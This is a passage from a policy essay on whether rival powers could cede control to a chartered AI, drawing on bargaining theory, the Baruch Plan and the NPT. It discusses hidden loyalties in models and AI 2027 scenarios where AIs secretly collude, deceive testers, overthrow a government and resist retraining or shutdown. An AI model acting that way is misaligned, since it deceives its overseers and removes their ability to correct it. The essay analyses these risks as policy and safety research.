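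Powell's rule depends on the speed of a shift in power as well as its size, and AI could shift power very quickly. Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between AI and humanity. He expects steady increases in data and computing power to cause sudden jumps in ability, and self-improving systems to gain power exponentially, so he proposes a cap on capability gains. The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them builds superintelligence.

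### Why both sides would doubt a charter

In the wars that Fearon and Powell study, power usually shifts because economies grow at different rates, whereas a charter would shift it deliberately. In a hypothetical example, a charter promises the leading state 60 of 100 units and the other members 40, and each side would lose 10 units in a struggle for control of the system. Each side breaks the charter if it expects more from the struggle than from its promised share.

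If the leader has kept enough chips to have an 80% chance of winning a struggle for control, it can expect 70 units from taking control back. That is more than the 60 it gets under the charter, so the other members cannot rely on their 40. If the leader has shipped its chips abroad and its chance has dropped to 30%, the others can expect 60 units from overriding it, so the leader's share is unsafe. They might dilute its votes or stop paying what they promised for its consent. Without outside enforcement, the charter holds only if the leader's chance of winning after the transfer is between 50% and 70%.

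A promised share is thus safe only if it roughly matches the power its owner still has, so a leader that demands a large share would have to keep a lot of power. To be sure of 75 units, it would need to keep a 65% to 85% chance of winning a struggle for control, and a state with those odds has ceded very little. If the leader does give up control, it has to trust the other members to keep to the terms or trust the AI to enforce them.

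### Why states bargain harder over longer agreements

Some promises are easy to enforce, but that makes their terms harder to agree on. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer they expect to be bound, the more they gain from favorable terms, and the longer each side will hold out for them.

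In one bargaining model, two states must choose between two agreements, and each waits for the other to give in. In one example, the winner gains 1 unit a year for as long as the agreement lasts, and each side loses 5 units for every year without one. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, they agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. The same formula gives 39% for a discount rate of 5%, and 10% for a rate of 1%. The discount rate includes the chance that events will end the agreement, so patient governments negotiating something permanent have the most reason to delay.

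Fearon finds the pattern in several cases. Russia and Japan have put up with poor relations for decades over the Kuril Islands, because a territorial settlement would probably last. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community let one deadline after another pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. States settle short-lived matters, such as a joint intervention in currency markets, much faster. He admits that these cases are not a proper test, since nobody can measure how patient leaders are. His result is also less certain if the states can split the difference, because bargaining theory then gives no clear prediction.

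A charter for an AI that no state could remove would be an extreme case. A government could not correct a bad voting formula later, so each percentage point of voting weight would be worth a long delay. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, a state has less reason to hold out when the others may go ahead without it. The United States and China have little to fear from this, because a charter that lacked either one would leave out much of what it was meant to govern. Talks would also move faster if delay did serious harm to both governments, but a government that expects its lead to grow has a reason to wait.

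### Laboratory evidence

Governments' patience is hard to observe, so some researchers have turned to experiments. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had 72 students play a version of Fearon's model in anonymous pairs. Player A proposed a division of a resource. If player B rejected it, both lost a fifth of one period's resource, and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for as long as the game lasted. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first period and 70% in every later one, so B was about to lose its advantage. Half of the students knew that each period had a 30% chance of being followed by another, and the other half knew the chance was 70%.

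In theory, B should accept A's best opening offer when the game will probably be short and reject any offer when it will probably be long. In the second half of the experiment, when the students knew the game, B rejected 51% of first offers in the short version and 63% in the long one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clearer for generous offers. When A offered at least 70% of the resource, B rejected 35% of offers in the short version and 61% in the long one, where B faced a longer period of weakness.

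Rejection rates differed in the direction the theory predicts, but they did not match its exact predictions of zero and 100%. Tingley also changed only the expected length of the game, so his experiment does not show how much conflict the shift in power alone caused. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) isolated that effect and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and that private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This suggests that better intelligence about the other side's AI would not be enough to secure a deal.

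*War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) studied a slower shift. Over 21 periods, one player's relative strength rose in equal steps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. In each period, both players could keep an equal split of a resource or challenge it. A challenge wasted part of the resource and divided the rest by strength. The theory predicted that selfish players would fight in the first eight periods and the last eight, whether the resource was growing or shrinking. Conflict was most common when the resource shrank and least common when it grew, and players fought significantly less than predicted only when it grew. If people believe that AI will make everyone richer, they may be less inclined to exploit a shift in power. However, the players could not negotiate terms, and winning one period did not give them control of the next, so the experiment leaves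 out what makes ceding control dangerous.

Students in laboratory experiments risk a few dollars (those in Tingley's earned about $20 on average), and no experiment can reproduce a state's fear of permanent subjugation. The best evidence about that fear is a case in which a state with a monopoly on a decisive technology offered to share control of it.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, released a plan for international control. Consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of its reasoning. The report argued that inspectors could never police dangerous atomic plants if rival governments ran them. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control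 the world's uranium and thorium and operate every plant able to make bomb material. Governments would keep safer work, such as research and medical uses.

The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations. A government could seize those on its own soil, but everyone would notice, and other countries would have similar plants on theirs. In terms of the charter example, this was meant to keep each side's chance of winning a struggle within the range where nobody gains by starting one, so the report's plan did not depend on anyone's good faith.

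The order of steps was harder to agree on. Under the American proposal, the United States would share some knowledge early but could go on making bombs until a later stage, which governments still had to negotiate. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the proposal to the United Nations, said on 14 June 1946 that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control and punishment was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and work out the controls separately.

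The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to give up its leverage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its mines while the United States still had bombs, with no remedy if Washington then found a reason to keep them. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

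Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet government, which could expect to lose most votes in the United Nations of 1946, refused. Acheson thought the demand pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent, but the Soviet Union never gave it and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

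Historians disagree about why the plan failed. One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes him as seeing the American monopoly as a threat to the balance of power and being determined to build his own bomb. His scientists were already at work, with help from spies inside the American project. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections but still rejected international ownership of the plants, so a better order of steps would probably not have secured its agreement.

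Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the monopoly to last up to 20 years, while many scientists expected about five. A government that believed Groves had little reason to soften its terms. Fearon finds the same reasoning in a 1955 memo by John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, who argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up and that American bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished." On this view, disagreement over terms mattered more than the difficulty of enforcing a deal.

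These explanations are compatible. Stalin wanted a bomb partly because of the commitment problem, since no American promise could protect him as well as his own weapon would. Barton Bernstein, a historian critical of American policy, concluded that neither government would take the risks that the other required. But the commitment problem does not explain everything, because the Acheson-Lilienthal report offered a partial solution, and neither government adopted it without adding terms that the other was bound to reject.

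The case also shows a limit of the theory. The United States was about to lose its monopoly, and in Powell's theory a declining state in that position attacks. It did not attack, probably because a war would have been so damaging. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The failed bargain led to an arms race rather than a war.

Later agreements succeeded where states could detect a breach and respond to it. The Soviet Union kept refusing inspections on its soil because it feared that inspectors would spy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 needed no inspectors because, as Fearon notes, either side could detect a test in the atmosphere and resume its own. Satellites similarly made the missile limits of 1972 possible. A state that had ceded control to a chartered AI might detect a breach but be unable to respond.

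The closest parallel for AI is the position of the country that is behind. In 1946 the Soviet Union expected to catch up with the United States within years, and the American Baruch Plan would have prevented that while letting the United States keep its bombs until international controls were in place. China is only months behind in AI today, so an American offer to freeze the gap now and share control later would look much like the Baruch Plan. A charter that required the United States to hand over its chips before China had accepted inspection would repeat Andrei Gromyko's Soviet counterproposal, which called for destroying atomic bombs before a system of inspection was agreed.

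### What the remedies would cost

One remedy is to transfer power in small steps. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. A sudden jump, such as the one that comes with control of a mountain pass, is more dangerous. If war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake and the states are patient, fighting is certain only when the odds jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 20%, that is 25 percentage points. A charter that lowered the leader's chance of winning a struggle for control from 80% to 20% would therefore need at least three stages to keep each drop below that threshold.

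This result is about avoiding war rather than winning consent. The conceding state in the model accepts each new demand because the alternative is to fight, but a leading AI power under no such threat can decline the first step. It has good reason to decline if each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and their refusal led to a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

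States can transfer chips in batches, but they can't hand over the ability to switch off another state's data centres in small steps. Until the chartered AI has that ability, the leader can halt the process, and afterwards it may not be able to. Staging gives the members time to test the system but leaves the AI's authority provisional until the last step. If each stage took a year, AI progress could also change the balance of power faster than the scheduled transfers did.

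Exit clauses are a second remedy. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI training run for five years while a new organisation works out when states could safely relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. About 72% of the 86 agreements in one study require longer notice, but Finke chose four months because a state outside the agreement could build a frontier data centre in about that time.

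An exit clause makes a charter easier to negotiate. In Fearon's model, a 9% yearly chance that the agreement will end has about the same effect as raising the discount rate from 1% to 10%, which increases the chance of a deal within a year from 10% to 63%. But states cannot rely on a charter that any member can leave. The United States used the exit clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fixed term has a similar weakness. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. He accepts a withdrawal clause but would drop it if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

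The third remedy is to keep the transfer reversible, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed to do by spreading atomic plants around the world. The members of a charter could place its data centres in several countries, so that no single seizure would decide the outcome. They could also split the model weights or share the means to shut the system down for the same purpose. To reach a balance, however, the United States would have to let others hold much of the computing power it now has, and Washington would want to be able to undo that large transfer too.

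Reversibility protects the members by limiting the AI. If the United States or China can shut out the system with consequences it is willing to accept, the AI has no final authority over that state. This limit matters little for an AI that monitors a treaty, but it matters a good deal for one that enforces it. An AI that rules would need final authority, so it could not be reversible in this sense.

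The nuclear plan also relied on other governments having time to respond. A government that seized a uranium plant in the 1940s would have needed months to produce bombs. If it seized a data centre with a working copy of the model, it could start using the model the same day. Spreading out the data centres would deter seizure only if the other members kept their own copies running and ready to respond at all times.

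## Whether rivals could trust an AI to keep the bargain

Even with staged transfers, exit clauses and scattered data centres, a charter still depends on the power each member keeps. A bolder proposal is to give the AI itself a mandate to enforce the bargain, no matter who later becomes stronger.

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the commitment problem persists because no higher authority punishes a state that breaks its word. Citizens, by contrast, can rely on contracts because their state enforces them. States have sometimes created such an authority, as the American states did when they handed control of armed force to a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted a global institution that far. The essay suggests that an AI might be different because it could come with strong guarantees of following one set of rules indefinitely. It could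 also examine each side's secrets without passing them on, which would ease the problem of private information.

In the earlier example, the charter promises the leader 60 units out of 100. The other members could not rely on their 40 if the leader still had an 80% chance of winning a struggle for control. An AI that fought whoever started the struggle would lower those odds, so the promised shares would no longer have to match the power each member kept.

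The argument needs four premises:

1. The parties can agree on the AI's mandate.
2. Each party can check that the AI has that mandate and no hidden loyalty.
3. Nobody can alter the mandate later without the others' consent.
4. The AI has enough power to enforce it.

### Agreeing on the mandate

Negotiating a mandate may reopen the original dispute. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that fear of the same catastrophe does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who receives the gains. To attract China, the plan offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal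 that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

The two countries would also want the AI to protect different things. Aarne and Petrie expect a laggard to ask for a guarantee that no state will get far ahead. A leader would much rather keep its lead and promise to respect other states' sovereignty, for instance by not developing weapons that could disable their nuclear forces. The laggard has reason to refuse, because it may be too weak to renegotiate by the time somebody invents a weapon that the promise does not cover.

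*Freeing Thucydides* argues that rivals with incompatible goals can still reach a deal, since rational rivals would prefer even a weighted lottery to a costly fight. The exception is a party that values the other's losses for their own sake, a case the essay treats as contrived. It seems less contrived for great powers, because a government that cares about its rank gains something whenever its rival loses, and no division of resources can put both countries first.

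Timing makes a mandate harder to write well. A deal to share future resources is most attractive while neither state knows who will win, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) concedes that the means of enforcing it would be relatively untested that early.

An early mandate would also have to cover unforeseen technology. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents that refuse orders that would breach a treaty, treats loopholes as one of the main obstacles. It considers having the agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules for interpreting treaties, or creating a special tribunal to settle doubtful cases. A tribunal would help with gaps in the text, but it would return some of the AI's authority to people whom governments appoint and can pressure.

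### Checking for hidden loyalties

Hardware could do part of the checking. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the tamper-resistant security processors in Aarne and Petrie's agreement could let one state verify what another's chips had computed without seeing its secrets. States might still suspect a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

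Another proposal is for inspectors to test one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one. But a thief might need only one doctored chip to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of testing that chip.

Such hardware could in principle show both governments that they were running the same model and that it came from the agreed training run, but not what the model would do once it had real power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, explains that a developer who trains a model to follow a written specification cannot rule out that it is complying only for now, as a means to some other end, or that it will stop complying when it meets a situation unlike its training. A hidden loyalty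 would be even harder to find, because whoever planted it would want it to stay dormant during tests.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, cannot yet establish whether an AI would keep the bargain. It can expose some deceptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, mention research which found that models sometimes give citations that they represent internally as fake. But as of late 2026 researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model works, so they cannot determine its goals by examining its weights. Signs of a hidden loyalty would give the parties good reason to reject a model. Finding no signs would be much weaker evidence that the model had no such loyalty, since the loyalty might depend on a trigger that no tester had tried.

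*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how a United States with far superior AI could reassure other countries, lists two related unsolved problems: training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour developers intend, and countries lack ways to prove to one another that their AI systems have particular properties.

*Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not reveal how it will behave and that one side could sabotage a jointly trained AI. It argues that states need only enough assurance to prefer the deal to the alternative. Two rivals could train the AI together, inspect it and hold its weights in joint custody, whereas they have never been able to inspect a human official's mind. Joint ownership also removes a common obstacle to inspection, because neither side gives away a secret by opening a model that both already have.

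The reply is sound as bargaining theory, since distrust of the AI leads a state to demand more in return for its consent and rules out a deal only when it is severe. In practice, each government would have to estimate the risk of trusting the AI, which current tools cannot measure, and the two estimates might differ widely. The AIs that have the most information about the new system would also be the ones that helped to build it.

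### Locking the rules

Even a mandate that passed every test would be of little use if one state could rewrite it afterwards. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose a ruleset agreement, in which the security processors block any computation that breaks a common set of rules. For example, a chip might block a training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power unless the model has passed safety checks.

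A small group of major states or blocs would act as approvers. Manufacturers would build the approvers' cryptographic keys into every device, and the device would accept new rules only if every approver had signed them, so any approver could veto them. Every ruleset would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, to stop anyone from staying on an old version. If the approvers could not agree on a new ruleset, a majority could extend the old one, so that no single state could shut down the world's chips by refusing to sign.

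Chips whose rules had expired could fall back on a baseline ruleset that would always permit small computations, and perhaps some larger ones the approvers had already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. A chartered AI's weights and mandate could be locked in the same way as the chips' rules, so that changing either would need every approver's signature.

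The main danger is a flaw in the lock on the chips. Suppose one state finds a software bug that unlocks all its chips at once. Its rivals' chips stay restricted, because lifting the rules requires the cheating state's signature. A majority can extend the old rules, which keeps the rivals' chips running but restricted. If the rules expire instead, the chips shut down or revert to a stricter baseline. Either way, the rivals must break their own locks or build new chips while the cheating state pulls ahead.

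Plain verification avoids this trap. The processors only report what each chip has done, so a state that learns of a breach can drop the limits at once. With Aarne and Petrie's values, a state that keeps the agreement gets 1, and one that breaks it can expect 1.35 (1.5 × 0.9) times its chance of winning the race that follows. If quick detection limits that chance to, say, 55%, cheating is worth 0.74. If a loophole raises the chance to 85%, cheating is worth 1.15, and a state that expects its rival to find such a loophole may refuse to sign.

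Rulesets have advantages too. States can leave a verification agreement overnight, and the race that follows could be sudden and dangerous because everyone would have large stocks of unrestricted chips. A ruleset would slow the collapse, especially if cheaters had to tamper with their chips one by one. Aarne and Petrie write that a ruleset would be more stable than verification if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough to gain a decisive advantage, because a report of the breach would come too late. In 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible, but it is more plausible in a world that already has superintelligence, where a chartered AI would have to work.

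### Giving the AI enough power

A locked mandate still has to be enforced. The agents in *Treaty-Following AI* would need the least outside force, because they belong to the state they restrain and would carry out all of its orders except those that breached the treaty. *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that because a state acts only through its agents, other states will hesitate to sign an agreement with it unless it can show that those agents will comply. Treaty-following agents would restrain a government more as AI took over more of the work of armies and ministries. But refusing an order does not punish the government that gave it, and that government could turn to human soldiers or to a model without the restriction.

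*AI 2027* describes a more forceful design in which two states gradually replace their chips with new ones that run only a common AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a state that breaks the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. If each state began with 100 units of computing power, the defector would have 70 units against 130.

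The United States, however, has far more computing power than China, with 72% of the world's total against 10%, according to Epoch AI. If both had replaced 30% of their chips and the United States then broke the treaty, it would still control about 50% of the world's computing power, against 32% for China and the replaced American chips combined. It would lose this advantage only after replacing about 43% of its chips. Computing power is a crude measure of strength, but China would have to rely on American goodwill for much of the changeover, and the AI was supposed to remove that need.

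The United States could remove this worry by replacing its chips first. That would be safe if the AI were impartial, because the AI would also use the new chips to oppose a Chinese breach, but it would strengthen China if the AI were secretly loyal to China.

Control of chips alone would not be enough, because a government could cut the electricity to the new data centres on its soil unless the AI also had the means to stop it. *Freeing Thucydides* accepts this and describes an AI that controls weapons. It predicts that leaders will agree because they will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, and those systems will explain to them why a deal is better than the alternative.

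### The case of Consensus-1

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China adopt a common AI called Consensus-1. The story is a forecast written as fiction, so it is not evidence that such an AI would work, but it is detailed enough to show how the four premises might fit together or fail.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Designers | The American AI Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, both secretly pursuing their own goals | The American AI Safer-4, which is loyal to its overseers, and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2, which is not |
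| Public terms | An AI that wants America, China and everyone else to flourish | A peace treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want |
| Real terms | A compromise between the goals of the two AIs | Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest |
| Result | Consensus-1 exterminates humanity in 2030 | A coup topples China's government around 2030, and a world government forms under the UN's name and American control |

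In the Slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 negotiates a deal with Safer-4 behind Beijing's back. Each side's share reflects its power, but DeepCent-2 gets a few per cent more for agreeing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The two AIs then design Consensus-1 to put their treaty above any later order or attempt at retraining, and they design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The same mechanism enforces both the public treaty and the secret one. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while Beijing hears only about the public treaty.

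In both endings, Consensus-1 has ample power and does what its designers intended, and nobody alters its mandate. But the checking fails, and at least one government does not know what the mandate is. In the Slowdown ending, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run American tests on their own machines. The tests find nothing wrong, perhaps because DeepCent-2 is in charge of security there. A leader who lets trusted AIs vet the deal, as *Freeing Thucydides* expects, is vulnerable to the same kind of deception.

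Critics doubt that humans would keep even as much control as they have in the Slowdown ending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is known for its pessimism about controlling superintelligence. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the Race ending the only realistic one of the two and says that the Slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, explained that in the Race ending humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone. If so, the treaty that Consensus-1 guarantees is between two AIs, and no human government is really a party to it.

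Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending and admit that the Slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They argue that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a company's specification can also align it to a treaty. This is plausible, but an AI could then guarantee a treaty only after somebody had solved alignment, the hardest part of the problem. Even then, most people might have no say. In the Slowdown ending, a committee of technology executives and American officials controls the AIs, and Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether it would return power to democratic institutions or keep it permanently.

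### An AI that nobody can correct

Even if the two governments could verify Consensus-1's loyalty to the treaty, they would still have to live with any mistake in the treaty itself, such as a badly drafted clause or a division of resources that proved disastrous. To hold a superpower to the treaty, the AI must be able to defeat that superpower's attempts to retrain it or switch it off. But a government trying to repair a faulty AI would take the same steps as one trying to escape its obligations. If the AI gave way whenever a government reported a fault, a government could escape the treaty by falsely reporting one.

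*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes a compromise in which states would keep collective off-switches over an international AI body and could intervene alone in extreme cases. If the switch required both American and Chinese consent, the two could stop a fault that harmed them both, but if a fault favored one country, that country could withhold its consent. If either could use the switch alone, the AI would bind neither of them. Both versions also depend on the switch working against a superintelligence that had reason to disable it.

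Forethought suggests more modest deals that expire or cover only certain resources. These would limit the damage from a mistake, but the stronger state could wait for a deal to expire. The AI Futures Project itself now recommends something quite different from Consensus-1. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe *AI 2040* as a plan to spend a cautious decade solving alignment while "keeping the whole thing reversible". A reversible plan fits better with both governments' insistence on human control, but it gives up the permanent guarantee that made an AI enforcer attractive.

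If an AI is strong enough to bind a superpower, the superpower cannot correct it if it is flawed. Washington could ask for its own off switch as a safeguard, but Beijing would demand one too, and each would again have to rely on the other's promise not to use its switch.

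## What the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged, and with whom

Neither promises nor an AI that enforces them would remove the risk of ceding control, so a leading state will want something in return for accepting it. Governments have exchanged benefits for restraint in a dangerous technology before, and the usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, all but five of which have agreed to do without nuclear weapons. Most states, then, will renounce a technology of great military value if the terms are right, though nearly all of those that renounced nuclear weapons had none to give up.

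### The exchange, article by article

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

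In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. This mostly commits them to protecting a privilege they already had good reason to protect. The United States did give something up, because it had been considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a say over the missiles.

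The other members give up far more. Under Article II, they may not receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Under Article III, they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, to all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five have no such duty, although they have opened some civilian plants to inspectors on their own terms. Article III also forbids every party to export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

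Article IV sets out what non-nuclear states received in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. It affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge, with special regard for poorer countries. It doesn't specify how much anyone must supply, or when. In Article V, the nuclear powers also agreed to make nuclear explosions available for peaceful work such as excavation, at a price that excluded research costs, but they never supplied any.

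Article VI, the treaty's disarmament promise, commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and specifies no number of warheads.

Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It also called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty would last. In May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up their one scheduled chance to make renewal depend on disarmament. They also can't amend the treaty by majority vote alone, because Article VIII requires all five nuclear powers to consent.

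The nuclear powers therefore kept their weapons and gave states that might have become rivals reasons not to build their own. They offered technology that several of them were already exporting and a promise, with no deadline, to negotiate disarmament. As evidence about AI, the treaty shows that leaders can sometimes induce laggards to hold back, but it offers very little evidence about what would persuade a leader to cede control. The nearest exceptions are four states that gave up bombs, none of them a leading nuclear power. South Africa dismantled its own six, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over Soviet warheads left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

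### Whether the technology bought the restraint

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might acquire nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine states have them today. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, traces such forecasts in the magazine Asterisk. Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had built one by then, and India and South Africa did so later. After India's first test, in 1974, the CIA judged that ten other countries had the means and the incentive to build a bomb. Only three went on to do so: Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa.

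Comparing forecasts of nuclear proliferation with what happened overstates what the treaty achieved, because the forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would build one. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation, but only three had nuclear weapons at the time. If most countries never wanted them, the comparison credits the treaty with restraint that would have happened anyway.

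McNamara's list suggests another explanation, which is protection by a nuclear ally. Of the four countries on it that never built a bomb, Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies, and only Sweden was neutral. The four that did build one, including China after it fell out with the Soviet Union, had no nuclear power they could count on to defend them. Eight cases prove little, but they fit Robichaud's account, in which both superpowers protected allies on condition that they gave up their own nuclear ambitions.

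Pressure may also help explain why nuclear weapons spread slowly. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, credit American persuasion and coercion of both friends and enemies with helping to slow the spread, and argue that these methods are losing their effect. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs when the suppliers of nuclear technology act as a cartel, and that more can when great powers compete for customers. After India's test, the main exporters formed such a group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

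*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the superpowers had to collude to coerce states that refused to comply, but could do so only if most states complied willingly because the treaty's terms suited them. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 states could build a bomb and the superpowers are willing to coerce at most five. The terms must then satisfy the other 25. If they satisfy only 20, ten states need coercing, some of them build one, and their neighbours begin to reconsider. A modest offer of technology could therefore matter a great deal even if it never changed a determined government's mind, because it keeps the number of hold-outs small.

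Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the regime had reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier studies had not found. Historians have questioned parts of the account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Leopoldo Nuti puts more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the nuclear parity that forced both superpowers to accept the status quo, and Hal Brands points out that the pressure was not constant. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

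Robichaud thinks that a global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than alliances, export controls or pressure. He ties it to the taboo against using them, which began to form as details of Hiroshima and Nagasaki became public. The norm was also easy to accept, because most of the treaty's members had no enemy that called for a bomb, and many had no industry that could produce one. They gave up little by renouncing it, and they gained some valuable assurance that their neighbours would do the same. Latin American governments had already begun seeking such assurance from one another without the superpowers. Their Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from the region, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed it.

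Article IV offered treaty members access to civilian nuclear technology. If states joined for that reason, suppliers should have favoured members. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000, found that suppliers helped their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. It found very little sign that they were trying to strengthen non-proliferation. A government that could get reactors through such ties did not need to join the treaty for them. India never joined, and it made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

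India's case may be part of a pattern. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. This was true even of aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, because the same skills and materials can be used for weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link for technical aid that the IAEA has given since 1972 for the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps by which a country makes and reprocesses reactor fuel. The IAEA, which carries out inspections for the treaty, may therefore have helped a few of the weapons programmes it was supposed to prevent.

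These are statistical associations, and the causation may partly run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. The absolute risk was also low. Countries signed over 2,000 agreements in that half-century, but only five states outside the original five ever built a weapon. An agreement could have doubled a country's chance of seeking the bomb and still left it very small. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that energy programmes also hold countries back, because they make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. A reactor could plausibly make a bomb easier to build and also give a government more to lose by pursuing one.

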